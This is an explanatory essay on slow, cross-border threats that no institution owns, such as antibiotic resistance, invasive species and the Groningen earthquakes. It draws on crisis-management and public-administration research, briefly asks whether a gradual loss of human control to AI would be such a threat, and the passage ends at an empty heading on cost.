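# Slow cross-border threats that no institution owns, and whether gradual loss of control to AI would be one

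## What does it mean for a threat to have no owner?

An ownerless threat is a danger that many institutions deal with in part but none can stop. Such threats usually build up over years or decades and cut across government departments, economic sectors and national borders. Examples include antibiotic resistance, groundwater depletion and orbital debris. Many institutions do useful work on parts of each problem, but no single institution combines the duty to deal with the whole, the ability to do so and accountability for failure.

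The spread of one resistance gene illustrates how this comes about. Colistin is an old and rather toxic antibiotic that doctors reserve for severe infections when other drugs fail. Farmers in many countries meanwhile mixed it into pig and poultry feed to prevent disease and speed up growth. In 2015 a team in China reported finding a gene, *mcr-1*, in pigs, shop meat and hospital patients. The gene makes the gut bacterium *E. coli* resistant to colistin and passes easily from one bacterium to another. *mcr‐Mediated Colistin Resistance in Escherichia coli* (Joy, Mouree and colleagues, 2026), a review of 28 studies, reports that researchers had detected it in more than 50 countries within four years. It turned up in livestock, sewage and river water as well as in patients. Flights are a likely link between countries, since *Aircraft lavatory wastewater surveillance for movement of antimicrobial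 resistance genes* lists multi-drug-resistant bacteria among the pathogens that air travel has spread.

A bacterium with this gene could travel from a farm into a river, from the river into a hospital patient, and with the patient onto a plane. Typically an agriculture ministry regulates the farm, a water or environment agency the river, and a health ministry the hospital. Aviation and border authorities take over at the airport, and another state does after landing. Each can do its job properly and the gene can still spread. This route is an illustration, since Joy and colleagues warn that figures on how common the gene is in each place cannot show which way it moved. That uncertainty is part of the problem, because if nobody can prove that the infection came from the farm, the agriculture ministry can easily deny responsibility when the hospital complains.

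### Mandate and owner

A mandate is the set of tasks and powers that law or agreement gives an institution. Every authority on the route from farm to airport has one, but owning a threat requires more than a mandate. A working test of ownership has four parts.

A threat has an owner if a single body meets four conditions. The body must have a duty to act on the threat, not just permission. It must have the authority to set rules for the people whose conduct feeds the threat, or to order them to stop. It must have the money, staff, information and technical skill to use that authority. And it must answer to someone, such as a parliament, a court or a council of member states, for what becomes of the threat, not just for holding meetings and writing reports. If no body meets all four conditions, the threat is ownerless, even if a dozen bodies meet two or three.

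This definition is stricter than ordinary usage, in which a department "owns" a problem once it is listed as responsible for it. A body with a duty but no authority can only ask others to act. If it has authority but no duty, it may look at the problem and decide that other work comes first without breaking any rule. Even a body with both can't act without means. Answerability is perhaps the easiest part to overlook, because its absence causes no visible trouble at first, but neglect goes on longer when nobody has the right to ask about it.

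We can say definitely whether a threat has an owner only once it is clear whether the threat in question is a single incident or the trend behind it. For slow threats, it is nearly always the trend. In her chapter on antimicrobial resistance in *Understanding the Creeping Crisis* (2021), edited by Arjen Boin, Magnus Ekengren and Mark Rhinard, Alina Engström observes that people who concentrate on single outbreaks can point to specific owners of specific events, but that this leaves aside the question of who should deal with the root causes. The hospital usually owns an outbreak on one ward, but it does not own the worldwide rise in resistance that made the outbreak possible.

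The four conditions also come in degrees. Every public body has a limited budget, and one that can fine polluters but not close them down still has some authority. A sensible test is whether the body has enough of each to change the course of the threat.

### Three ways of lacking an owner

In some cases nobody has a mandate. *The new Twilight Zone between crisis and risk management* (Boin and Lodge, 2019) comes closest to a general account of this. It starts with two long-established kinds of work, risk management and crisis management. Risk managers monitor, inspect and regulate dangers that they can define and whose likelihood they can estimate, and they work without urgency. Crisis managers take over when a danger has materialised, and work under high uncertainty and high urgency. A slow threat has the uncertainty of a crisis and the low urgency of a risk. Risk managers cannot assess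 its consequences properly, and crisis managers do not take it on because it has not yet crossed their threshold. Boin and Lodge find no established governance structures for threats that fall between the two, and little knowledge of who is or should be paying attention to them.

A rough example is the radicalisation that may take place in refugee camps among foreign fighters whose home countries barred their return. Officials in those countries tended to treat the danger as external. The example is only rough because an official who sees a matter as outside his mandate may be wrong about the law. Pure cases are hard to find, since some office usually turns out to have a small part of the responsibility.

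Far more often, many bodies have partial mandates. According to *From microbe to metaphor*, an article on virus-like problems in organisations, US state governors assumed in early 2020 that the federal government would take charge of the coronavirus response, while responsibility was shifting back to the states. Duty, authority, means and answerability all existed somewhere in the American system, but no single body held all four for the whole country. Laboratories and manufacturers developed test kits without much coordination, and some of the kits worked only in certain labs.

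Other threats have a named owner that lacks the power to act. Engström reports that when a resistant strain of the bacterium *Klebsiella pneumoniae* spread through Israeli health care in 2006, the Ministry of Health had no mechanism to detect it or to intervene. This condition looks like ownership to the public, so it is the hardest of the three to spot before something goes wrong.

The rest of the Israeli case is more encouraging. Infection control specialists began meeting regularly, shared their data, and helped assess the situation and respond to it. One of them, Mitchell Schwaber, later helped a World Health Organization (WHO) committee draw up global guidelines on this type of bacteria. A threat without an owner can therefore still get a response, but there is no assurance that one will come, or that it will last once the volunteers have other things to do.

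### The creeping crisis

Crisis researchers have a related concept, the "creeping crisis". *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard, 2020) proposed a definition of it because the usual definition of a crisis fits slow threats badly. Usually, a crisis is said to exist when political and administrative elites perceive a threat to a society's core values or life-sustaining systems, and believe that they must deal with it urgently and under deep uncertainty. A threat that takes twenty years to mature may endanger the same values and systems without ever seeming urgent.

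The new definition therefore keeps the endangered values and systems and drops the urgency. In its place stand four features. The threat "evolves over time and space"; precursor events foreshadow it; the attention it gets from politicians and society varies; and authorities address it "impartially or insufficiently". (The word "impartially" looks like a slip for "partially": in the 2021 volume the same researchers gloss this element as a partial or insufficient response.)

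Evolution over time and space means that the threat has a long incubation and no clear beginning or end. It can stall, speed up or reverse, and it may surface far from where it started. Precursor events are the small incidents it produces along the way, such as forest fires in the case of climate change, or leaks of personal data where companies and governments are amassing it. Boin and colleagues argue in the 2021 volume that officials tend to handle each one as a separate incident rather than as the warning it should be, and that their success in doing so creates a false sense of closure. They compare this to a near miss at a busy airport, after which investigators deal with the inattentive controller and everyone forgets that too many planes use the airport.

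In the definition, "varying attention" means attention from experts, the media and politicians, whose concern need not rise or fall together. This makes the concept partly subjective. The potential for damage grows whether or not anyone notices, but whether a society treats that growth as a crisis depends on what its people come to believe.

The insufficient response needs more caution than the rest because it is part of the definition, not a finding. A slow threat that the authorities handle well never qualifies as a creeping crisis, so a list of creeping crises, however long, cannot show how often slow threats get a competent response. The researchers seem aware of this, since one of their questions for future work is what successful management of a creeping crisis would look like.

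The definition of a creeping crisis doesn't mention ownership, which is instead listed as an open research question: "What determines administrative and political ownership of creeping crises?" Another open question is when, how and under which conditions ownership shifts during a crisis. Boin and colleagues offer a partial answer, similar to the argument about the twilight zone. Some professionals manage agreed risks and others manage full-blown crises. A creeping crisis is neither, so its ownership tends to be ill-defined and an organised early response is unlikely. They add that leaders have a political reason to avoid ownership. A leader who recognises a creeping crisis becomes responsible for it and takes the blame for whatever follows, and may calculate that the damage will arrive after he has left office.

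These are reasoned conjectures, drawn from older theories about complex systems, political agendas and blame. For the 2021 volume, the editors asked contributors to eight short case studies who, if anyone, had taken ownership. The answers differ from case to case, and the editors present the collection as a proof of concept, so this evidence leaves open what decides ownership. The question is harder to settle because neither work defines ownership. Two readers may disagree about whether a threat has an owner only because one is asking who has a duty to act and the other who has the power to.

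### Attention, solutions and will

People often blame a missing owner when the real problem is a lack of attention. The two go together, but Boin and colleagues give inattention the larger role. They conclude from their cases that experts had documented nearly every threat thoroughly, and that the hard part was getting politicians and the public to notice. This rival explanation has some force, because a legislature that ignores a threat is unlikely to make anyone responsible for stopping it.

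Yet a threat can have either attention or an owner without the other. Boin and Lodge describe risk managers who look after known dangers with little involvement from the heads of their organisations. Antimicrobial resistance, on the other hand, was the subject of a WHO resolution in 1998 and a high-level United Nations meeting in 2016, but Engström still found that the response lacked an owner. Attention also fades, as it did after the first wave of Covid-19, when societies quickly went back to normal. An owner matters partly because it has to keep working on a threat in the years when nobody else is thinking about it.

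Lacking a solution is different from lacking an owner. Boin and colleagues quote the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky's phrase "no solution, no problem" for the habit of ignoring troubles that nobody knows how to cure. Often a cure exists in principle but is hard to adopt because people depend on whatever produces the threat, such as cheap antibiotics or free movement. But a body can own a problem that it cannot solve. A finance ministry with a chronic budget deficit has the duty, the authority and the staff to deal with it, and answers to parliament every year, yet the deficit may persist. Researchers call a widely recognised problem that policymakers find hard to solve a "wicked problem", which does not imply that it lacks an owner. Appointing an owner for a threat without a known remedy would not remove the threat, but it might still be worthwhile, if only because someone would then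 have to look for a remedy.

Lack of will is the hardest of the three to tell apart from a missing owner, because in both cases outsiders see only that nothing happens. The earthquakes in the Dutch province of Groningen were a case of lack of will. Gas extraction there set off small quakes that damaged houses over many years. Residents could turn only to NAM, the consortium that extracted the gas, and NAM long denied the problem. Alexander Verdoes and Arjen Boin, in their chapter on the case, describe how NAM and the Ministry of Economic Affairs pursued profit and tried to keep the quakes from attracting attention. The gas brought the state a great deal of money. The government eventually moved to end production almost 50 years before the field would have run empty, which shows that it had been able to stop the threat earlier but had not wanted to.

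Even in Groningen, will, duty and means shifted together, as they probably do in most real cases. The government's responsibility widened through a series of decisions, which suggests that its duty to the residents was weaker at the start. It also needed substitutes for Groningen gas, and foreign supply contracts had to expire. By the end the field was no longer economically viable, so giving it up was a smaller sacrifice. A rough way to separate the three is to ask what would happen if the head of the responsible body changed her mind tomorrow. A change of mind at the ministry could have reduced the danger in Groningen a good deal, but no single official's change of mind would be enough on the route from farm to river to hospital to airport.

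Some researchers now fear a gradual loss of control to AI, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over the work people do in them. Would this decline have an owner under the four-part test if it were spread across finance, media, public administration and defence? Would the answer change because AI systems, unlike resistance genes, have identifiable developers?

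## What happens when a crisis crosses borders, policy fields and time?

A transboundary crisis crosses borders between jurisdictions, policy fields or periods of time. Several bodies are each responsible for part of the response, as with the resistance gene that moves from farm to hospital, and they have to work together, often for the first time. Researchers have mainly studied emergencies such as pandemics, bank failures and blackouts, so applying their findings to threats that develop over decades requires some care.

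### Boundaries and tasks

In *Managing transboundary crises*, Ansell, Boin and Keller (2010) explored how crossing boundaries adds to the difficulties that authorities face in any crisis. They wanted to start a discussion among crisis researchers about the administrative capacities that such crises demand. Boin, Cadar and Donnelley (2015) developed a fuller framework in *Understanding Transboundary Crisis Management*, for the EU-funded research project TransCrisis. They distinguish hard boundaries, which are geographical or organisational, from soft ones, which are political, economic, legal or conceptual. Soft boundaries are open to dispute, since two governments may disagree about what the problem is, what caused it and who should deal with it. The more boundaries a crisis crosses, the harder it is to manage.

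The framework lists seven tasks, each of which needs its own capacity. Detection means recognising an emerging threat in time. It depends on constant vigilance, contact with experts, willingness to act on faint signals and some tolerance of false alarms. Sense-making means collecting and sharing information until officials all have the same understanding of the situation. They need a method they have rehearsed together. National borders cause problems early, because governments are reluctant to share information about threats on their own territory.

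Joint decision-making is harder still. Within a country, the law usually allows one office to take charge when the government declares a crisis. No such law exists between states, so they need an agreed way to deliberate quickly when nobody is clearly in command. Coordination means identifying the right partners, watching how they work together and stepping in where cooperation breaks down. Agencies see problems and work differently, and these differences grow when private firms take part or the partners are in different countries.

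Two of the tasks concern the public. Meaning-making is explaining the threat and giving people advice they can act on, and communication is getting that message to them. Both are harder when leaders must address audiences in several countries at once, so under the framework they should prepare the message together and link their press operations. The seventh task is accountability, which means leaders explain in public what they did before, during and after the crisis. States are reluctant to do this in front of an international body, which weakens answerability, the fourth condition of ownership, when several states share the work.

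Most of these capacities are habits and procedures. A related paper, *Managing Transboundary Crises: Requirements for a Dynamic Response*, likewise looks beyond the skills and equipment that authorities own to their ability to share, stage and recombine them quickly. In 2015 it was still a hypothesis that fulfilling the seven tasks improves the response, and the project set out to examine it.

Concentrating power across borders may be the hardest part. Governments never gave EU agencies the power to make decisions, so Boin is not surprised that the border agency Frontex accomplished so little in the 2015 immigration crisis. Moorkamp, Torenvlied and Kramer (2020) are less pessimistic in *Organizational synthesis in transboundary crises*, arguing that responders can balance central direction with autonomy and build coordination as they go.

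### How policymakers saw 81 crises

In *Transboundary Crises through the Eyes of Policymakers*, Hermann and Dayton (2009) tried to measure whether policymakers experience such crises as sudden and urgent. From 2004 onwards, graduate students at Syracuse University wrote more than 100 case studies of transboundary crises on a fixed template. A working group discarded roughly 30 per cent of them as superficial or incomplete, and pairs of trained coders turned the rest into data. In 77 of the 81 cases analysed, policymakers saw a high threat to their core values or interests. Hermann and Dayton then sorted these 77 by whether the policymakers felt short of time and whether the event had surprised them.

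Only 15 of the 77 cases, including the Madrid bombings and the Bhopal chemical spill, were crises in the textbook sense, with high threat, little time and surprise. In 55 cases policymakers believed they had time to act, and in 39 of those they had also anticipated the event. These 39 form the largest group, which includes the Thai currency crisis of 1997 and NATO's Kosovo crisis. A chief of staff to the Lithuanian prime minister and a head of disaster relief in a Chinese province told Hermann and Dayton that such events filled their inboxes every day.

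Policymakers were more confused in the 39 cases than in the textbook crises, even though they had warning and time. In 73 per cent of the 39 cases they were unsure what kind of crisis they faced, compared with 47 per cent of the textbook crises. In 71 per cent it was moderately or very unclear who was in charge, compared with 47 per cent. Authority moved to the top leadership in fewer than half of the 39 cases, and policymakers blamed one another about twice as often as in the textbook crises. Hermann and Dayton ask whether such events are bound to be seen as "belonging to no one" because they involve so many organisations.

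The pattern fits the idea of an ownerless threat, but the evidence is rough. Students wrote the cases, outside observers' views guided which ones were chosen, and the significance threshold was a lenient 10 per cent. Some of the percentages are also puzzling. The table gives 92 per cent for the seven cases that policymakers had anticipated but found urgent, which no count out of seven can produce. The data also cannot show which is cause and which is effect. Policymakers may spread authority because they have time, or a crisis may move slowly because so many agencies have a say in it.

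### Four deficits and four strategies

Critics of the EU's handling of the financial and refugee crises complained that its rules were too rigid and that they achieved too little, often making both complaints at once. *Dealing with Transboundary Crises in the European Union*, a TransCrisis white paper by Cabane and Lodge, sorts such complaints into four deficits. A deficit in central authority means that nobody at EU level leads or has the staff to lead. A deficit in prescriptiveness means that there are too few detailed common rules, so member states report and respond as they see fit. A deficit in flexibility means that the rules are uniform even though a crisis affects countries unevenly. A deficit in subsidiarity means a failure to appreciate what governments can do nationally or through arrangements outside the EU, such as the Pentalateral Energy Forum, in which some western European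 states cooperate on electricity.

Fixing one deficit tends to worsen another. More central authority leaves less room for subsidiarity, and more detailed rules leave less flexibility. Cabane and Lodge conclude that the EU cannot address all four deficits at once, and they compare four strategies, each with its own drawbacks.

Governments can respond ad hoc, usually at emergency summits. This costs little between crises and lets them tailor the response to each one, but it does nothing to prevent crises and leaves it unclear who will do what. Or they can strengthen EU-level bodies, which makes it clear who leads. But central officials then depend on national ones to provide information and carry out decisions, and citizens may not accept losses that a distant authority imposes.

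Another strategy is to build networks of EU and national authorities. These adapt well to crises that affect each member state differently, but they can end in gridlock, and they favour countries with the staff to take part. Finally, governments can keep their powers and agree on common standards or benchmarks. This avoids asking them to transfer authority, which they are reluctant to do, but oversight is weak. States tend to report information that they already collect and that makes them look good, and they have little reason to pay for precautions that mostly benefit their neighbours. Cabane and Lodge recommend combining the strategies and deciding clearly who leads each of the seven tasks.

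### Who could decide what: banks and invasive species

In a later article, *Un-solvable crises?*, Cabane and Lodge used documents and 135 interviews from 2016 to early 2018 to examine how such choices worked out in four fields. Banking and invasive species differ most clearly in who gained the power to decide.

Before the financial crisis, European governments largely trusted each national regulator to do the right thing. A few critics objected that regulators were protecting their own countries' banks. Governments changed their minds in 2011 and 2012, when Spain came close to default and they saw that one country's failing banks could endanger the whole currency area. The eurozone then created a banking union. The European Central Bank took over supervising large banks, and a new Single Resolution Board took over their "resolution", the orderly handling of those that fail.

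Invasive species are animals and plants that trade or travel carries to new places, where they cause damage. The EU's single market made their spread easier, while neither habitat law nor biodiversity law clearly covered them, at EU level or in the member states. In 2014 the EU adopted a Regulation with a common list of harmful species. Scientists assess candidates for the list, and a committee of national representatives then weighs the economic and social effects.

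| Decision | Eurozone banking | Invasive species |
|---|---|---|
| Setting common standards | The EU, through a single rulebook | The EU, through a single list of species |
| Watching for trouble | The European Central Bank for about 123 large banks; national authorities for thousands of small ones, under EU oversight | Member states |
| Ordering action in a crisis | The Single Resolution Board for large and cross-border banks, if the Commission and the Council approve | Member states |
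| Carrying it out | National authorities, under differing bankruptcy laws | National and local agencies, most of them with few staff for the task |

By the four-part test, a large eurozone bank in trouble comes fairly close to having an owner, although the Board needs two other institutions to approve its decisions. An invasive plant does not, because although the EU can list it and oblige member states to act, finding and removing it falls to administrations that often treat it as a low priority. Of the countries in the study, only the UK had a dedicated secretariat. The Commission had foreseen the lack of enthusiasm and chose a Regulation, which binds states directly, over a Directive, which they must first write into their own law. But the Regulation did not create the staff needed to carry out the duty it imposed.

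According to Cabane and Lodge, the difference arises because governments accept more authority and detailed regulation when they worry more that lax implementation elsewhere will cause a crisis at home. Bank failures spread fast and cost a great deal, so governments gave up much more power in banking. The researchers studied four fields, chosen partly for their differences, so their evidence can illustrate this explanation but hardly prove it.

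Neither arrangement ended the argument over who should decide. Italy used its own liquidation rules for troubled banks, including two small ones whose resolution the Single Resolution Board had judged not to be in the public interest. The failure of Silicon Valley Bank and the sale of Credit Suisse in 2023 reopened the debate about how much discretion national authorities should have over smaller banks. Centralising decisions about banks also weakened accountability, since national politicians now have to defend decisions they no longer make. Critics of the species list argue that one list cannot suit Europe's varied ecologies.

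### Why states cooperate in some crises and not in others

Donald Blondin and Arjen Boin put the question more generally in *Cooperation in the Face of Transboundary Crisis* (2020). In a conference draft of that article, Blondin, Boin and Ekengren treat a transboundary crisis as a collective action problem, a term from the economist Mancur Olson. If everyone benefits from a joint response whether or not they contribute, each state is tempted to leave the effort to others. The draft therefore proposes several conditions that favour cooperation.

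States are more likely to act together if the crisis exposes them in similar ways, because those that escape it would be taking on burdens for the rest. It also helps if leaving would do serious damage. The eurozone had no formal exit procedure, and the departure of one member threatened the whole currency. In the migration crisis of 2015 and 2016, however, the Schengen rules on open borders permitted temporary closures, and Hungary built fences. Public opinion can make compromise harder. In late 2015, 94 per cent of Swedes but only 28 per cent of Czechs said that their country should help refugees, whereas support for saving the euro held up. A ready solution makes agreement easier, particularly when time is short, and so do long experience of working together and an international body that can help with coordination.

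Some of these conditions matter more than others. The eurozone crisis hit Germany and Greece in very different ways and they still cooperated, so the damage leaving would have caused seems to have mattered more than equal exposure. But this is a reading of one case, and the draft does not test its hypotheses systematically.

The draft also describes how a joint response begins. Governments first agree that an urgent problem exists. They then have to accept that none of them can solve it alone and that acting together would work. They also need an institution that can support joint action.

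### Does this hold for slow threats?

Some of this research defines crises in a way that excludes slow threats. Boin, Cadar and Donnelley rule out the pension problem and climate change as long as there is no widely shared sense that something must be done very soon. LSE's *Introducing TransCrisis* similarly describes threats that escalate quickly and compel an urgent response. The white paper from the same project uses a broader definition and counts the growing weakness of pension systems as a "creeping" crisis. The definition matters in practice because crisis managers tend to wait until a threat counts as a crisis. *Crisis management from a relational perspective* (2024) points out that this label does not always depend on measurable damage.

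The account of boundaries applies best to slow threats, because states are reluctant to share information or take orders from abroad however fast a threat moves. *Transboundary crisis management* (Cabane, 2022) sums up the difficulty of these crises as the need to act urgently when authority is dispersed. In a slow threat, authority is just as dispersed, but no deadline forces those who hold it to work together. The 2015 list of boundaries also omits one that is important for slow threats, between those who could act now and those who will suffer later. The white paper comes closer to it when it notes that an EU of 28 members had a national election almost every two months, which made long-term decisions hard.

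Hermann and Dayton's 39 cases with time and warning are the closest thing to statistical evidence on slow threats. But even these cases began with a triggering event, and a slow threat such as a falling water table may never produce one. Without such an event, officials would probably find it no easier to agree on who is in charge, but the study cannot confirm this.

Under Blondin and colleagues' conditions, slow threats tend to fail at the first step, a shared sense of urgency, but they may do better than emergencies on repeated dealings. States that expect to deal with each other many times can reward cooperation and punish cheating, whereas in an emergency the immediate pressures may keep them from thinking that far ahead. A threat that lasts for decades gives them many chances to build trust, but this works only if governments care enough about their later dealings.

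The case of invasive species is somewhat encouraging, because member states accepted binding rules on them without a crisis like Spain's near-default. They agreed on a mandate, with a common list of species and a legal duty to act on it, but eradication still depended on the staff each country could spare.

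## Why do agencies that could act leave shared threats alone?

National agencies were not keen to remove invasive plants even when they had a legal duty to do so. For many shared threats, agencies don't even have that duty. Several have some power to act, and each knows that the others do too, but the threat keeps growing. Explanations of this inaction fall into three groups: what an agency stands to gain by acting, what its staff notice, and whether anyone can blame them afterwards.

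### Sharing the credit

In 2003 the law professor William Buzbee used the term "regulatory commons" for a problem that several regulators could address, so each tends to leave it to the others. The term alludes to the overuse of a shared resource such as a pasture, but in a regulatory commons the problem is too little regulation. Buzbee treats regulation as a political investment that officials make where they expect to claim credit for the result, so they have little incentive to address a harm spread across many jurisdictions.

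As an invented example, suppose that restricting an antibiotic in animal feed puts a burden of 10 units on an agency, counting money, staff time and quarrels with farmers, and that a successful rule earns 30 units of public credit. An agency with sole responsibility has a net gain of 20, so it acts. Now suppose that five agencies share responsibility and the public credits them equally because it can't tell who did what. Each gets 6 units of credit, which is less than the burden of acting, so none of them acts, although the rule would do as much good as before. With two agencies, each would get 15, so acting would still be worthwhile. With three, the credit would only equal the burden.

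The example assumes that one agency bears the whole cost, that the credit is divided equally whoever does the work, and that officials care only about cost and credit. If the five agencies also split the cost equally, each would bear a cost of 2 and receive 6 in credit, so all would gain. Officials who care about public health for its own sake may also act when the cost exceeds the credit, as the Israeli infection specialists seem to have done in 2006.

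Buzbee gives further reasons for staying out. The public is unlikely to blame any one regulator for the existing state of affairs, so inaction is fairly safe. A regulator also can't control the others, whose actions may make its own rule ineffective. If farmers can still get the drug through a channel that another agency regulates, the rule may have only a one-in-four chance of working. The expected credit then falls to 7.5, and even an agency that could claim all of it would lose by acting.

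Buzbee contrasts his account with the many prominent theories that predict regulators will do too much. His account and theirs may be compatible, since agencies could crowd into fields where success is visible and avoid those where nobody would notice it.

### When one actor is enough

Some tasks need only one actor. If five agencies learn that a chemical has leaked into a river, one public warning is enough. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) models such situations as a game. Every player receives a benefit *b* if at least one player acts, and nobody receives it if nobody acts. Each player who acts gives up an amount *c*, which is smaller than *b*.

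An agency in this game would act if it knew that the others would not, because *b* − *c* is better than nothing. In the example of shared credit, it would stay idle even then. But each agency in Diekmann's game has to guess what the others will do, and one that expects another to act would rather spare itself the effort. Diekmann links this to what the psychologists Darley and Latané called the diffusion of responsibility among bystanders at an emergency.

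If the players are alike and cannot consult one another, then in the standard solution each stays idle with the same probability *q*, and none can do better by changing course. A player who acts gets *b* − *c* for certain. A player who stays idle gets *b* unless all the *n* − 1 others stay idle too, for an average of *b*(1 − *q*^(*n*−1)). These payoffs are equal when *q*^(*n*−1) = *c*/*b*, so *q* = (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*n*−1)). The chance that all *n* players stay idle is *q*^*n*, or (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n*−1)).

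The table shows this chance for three levels of cost. A sole agency always acts, because the benefit exceeds the cost.

| Number of agencies | Cost is 10% of the benefit | Cost is 50% of the benefit | Cost is 90% of the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.89 |

When the cost of acting, *c*, is half the benefit, *b*, the chance that nobody acts rises from 0.25 with two agencies to about 0.42 with five. It then levels off, because it can never exceed *c*/*b*. At all but the lowest cost, going from one agency to two does more harm than all later additions combined. The agencies also gain nothing by holding back, since each gets *b* − *c* on average, the same as if it had acted for certain.

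The model assumes that everyone has the same costs and benefits, that they all decide at the same moment without talking, and that one act is enough. In *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma*, Bergstrom (2012) let only one of those who volunteer do the job, and found that larger groups still fail more often. The assumption that players can't talk matters more. Diekmann (1993) points out that the game also has solutions in which exactly one player acts and the rest rely on that player, but that players usually can't reach them without coordination. A duty rota would provide enough coordination.

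Experiments have not generally confirmed the formula's prediction that larger groups fail more often, and *Let George Do It* notes that examples of large groups overcoming the problem are easy to find. Agencies can also talk to each other, and a slow threat gives them years to do it, but without a deadline each can wait another year to see whether someone else acts. The model is most useful for tasks that one agency can do alone, such as raising an alarm. It is less useful for antibiotic resistance, which no single ministry can stop.

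### Blind spots and the defence of turf

An agency cannot weigh the costs and benefits of dealing with a threat its staff have not noticed. Bach and Wegrich, in *Blind Spots, Biased Attention, and the Politics of Non-coordination* (2019), look for the causes of such failures in routine decision-making. They argue that poor coordination usually comes from organisations trying to pursue their goals rationally, so it need not mean that the organisation or its staff are defective. With Martin Lodge, they describe four kinds of bias in a 2018 article for the LSE magazine *Risk & Regulation*.

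Selective perception is a unit's tendency to concentrate on its own goals. Organisations reward staff for delivering policies in their own area, even when this causes problems for others later. An official whose job is to raise pork production may know that antibiotics in feed can harm hospital patients and still spend little time on the problem.

A blind spot is a deeper problem, because staff do not know that they are missing anything. It often comes from the outlook of an organisation's dominant profession. Before the financial crisis, for example, regulators assumed that banks were able and motivated to manage their own risks. A regulator who makes that assumption has no reason to collect the information that would disprove it.

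Agencies want to survive, keep their autonomy, secure stable resources and be popular. These motives lead them to defend their turf by withholding information from rivals and disputing each other's competence. The same motives also lead them to refuse unpopular work, though this is less well known. Bach, Wegrich and Lodge call the result "underlap", a problem that no organisation wants to take on, and say it is much more common than overlap. Their short article gives no count, so this is a judgement by experienced observers. Overlap also has defenders, who value having a second authority that can step in when one fails.

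The remaining bias, which they call an Achilles' heel, comes from an organisation's structure. A steep hierarchy distorts information on its way to the top, while a flat organisation struggles to filter proposals and reach clear decisions. A warning about a slow threat could get lost in either.

Different biases need different remedies. Better incentives may persuade an agency to accept unwelcome work, but they will not help it see what its staff were never trained to look for. Governments can address such blind spots with procedures such as impact assessments, which require officials to consider a wider range of effects. They can counter selective perception by bringing several professions into a team or appointing a panel to challenge it. Bach and colleagues warn that officials learn to satisfy such procedures without changing what they do. When ministries must scrap two regulations for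 every new one, officials look for obsolete ones to scrap and reclassify their own proposals so that the rule doesn't apply.

### The problem of many hands

When a patient dies of a resistant infection, many people may have contributed a little. A vet may have prescribed an antibiotic, an official approved its use in feed, an engineer designed a treatment plant that let the bacteria through, and a hospital manager cut the cleaning budget. Each can truthfully say that the others contributed too. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands. Because many officials contribute in many ways to a modern state's decisions, it is difficult to hold any one of them morally responsible for the outcome.

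Thompson rejects two common solutions, holding the person at the top of the hierarchy responsible and holding the whole group responsible, because he thinks both distort the idea of responsibility. A minister may have known nothing about the treatment plant. If everyone in a department is equally to blame, the engineer who objected to the design is as guilty as the one who ignored the objection.

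Thompson prefers to judge each official personally, using two tests. Roughly, the causal test is whether the official's acts or omissions contributed to the outcome, and the volitional test is whether he acted knowingly and without compulsion. An official may answer the first by saying that the drug would have reached the farm without his signature, or the second by saying that nobody had told him about the resistance data. Investigators can check such excuses one at a time, so the problem of many hands is less hopeless than it sounds.

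Braham and van Hees (2009) go further in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*. They argue that claims of missing individual responsibility are "too quick" and arise mainly from the method used to look for it. The vet, the official, the engineer and the manager are better described as each being responsible for a different part of the result than as being responsible for nothing.

This debate is about moral responsibility after the event, but it also bears on whether officials act beforehand. An official who expects that nobody will be able to trace the damage to him has less reason to prevent it. The fourth condition of ownership, having to answer for what becomes of the threat, then has little force. This is an inference from Thompson's argument, and it depends on how much fear of blame motivates officials.

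### What voters reward

Elected politicians could insist that agencies act, if doing so benefited the politicians. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) examined whether American voters reward presidents for spending on disasters. They distinguished relief spending after a disaster, such as payments to farmers for lost crops or grants for clearing debris, from preparedness spending beforehand, such as flood-control works, firefighter training and hurricane plans.

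The study combined records of federal spending, disaster damage and votes in US counties for the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Some counties always lean towards one party or suffer more storms, so the analysis compared each county with its own average over time. It also removed swings that affected the whole country in a given year. It then tested whether the president's party did better than expected in a county that had received more money in the three years before the vote.

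Voters rewarded spending on disaster relief. Raising relief in a county from $1 to $10 per person went with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points for the president's party, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending brought no detectable gain. Its estimated effect was slightly negative, and precise enough to rule out a reward close to the one for relief. Malhotra (2012), in *Disaster Relief Helps the Incumbent*, later put the gain from doubling relief at about half a point, more than the roughly 0.3 points that the main estimate implies.

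Yet disaster preparedness seems to have been a bargain. Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar spent on it prevented about $7 of damage within one four-year election cycle and about $15 over its lifetime. Their margin of error is wide, running from under $2 to about $13 for the single cycle. The figures are also averages, and additional projects would probably prevent less damage per dollar than those the government had already chosen. Even so, from 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent an average of $195 million a year on preparedness, compared with $3.05 billion on relief.

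Healy and Malhotra tested several explanations for the difference. One was that voters might not credit a president for projects that outlast his term, but voters did not reward projects completed within one term either, nor did they reward large projects more than small ones. The clearest result was that voters rewarded relief only when it was paid directly to individuals. Relief that went to communities, for example to clear debris, did not help the president's party. Voters may therefore be responding more to money they receive than to relief itself. Preparedness spending rarely goes directly to individuals, and the estimate for the few cases where it did was too imprecise to be useful.

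Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) raise the main objection in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, which is that election results show what voters rewarded, and this may differ from what voters want. In their national surveys of Americans, large majorities supported more spending on prevention, even if it meant higher taxes or less relief. Respondents also favoured hypothetical candidates who invested in prevention over those who spent on relief. State and local ballot measures on disaster prevention were as likely to pass as other measures.

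Gilens and colleagues suggest that voters seldom hear about prevention, whereas relief follows an event already in the news. They also cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed their constituents cared more about relief than prevention. Politicians who believe this have little reason to publicise their work on prevention, so voters don't hear of it and cannot reward it.

Both studies may be right, because voters are shown prevention as an explicit choice in a survey or on a ballot paper but not in a presidential election. A president who builds a levee still gains little, but if that is because voters don't know about it, publicity could change that. Healy and Malhotra could not test this because they had no measure of media coverage.

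Their study complicates the idea that threats are neglected because no institution owns them. The federal government already had programmes, money and legal powers for disaster preparedness and still neglected it, so fragmented responsibility is hardly the main explanation in that case.

### Is the real obstacle the cost?

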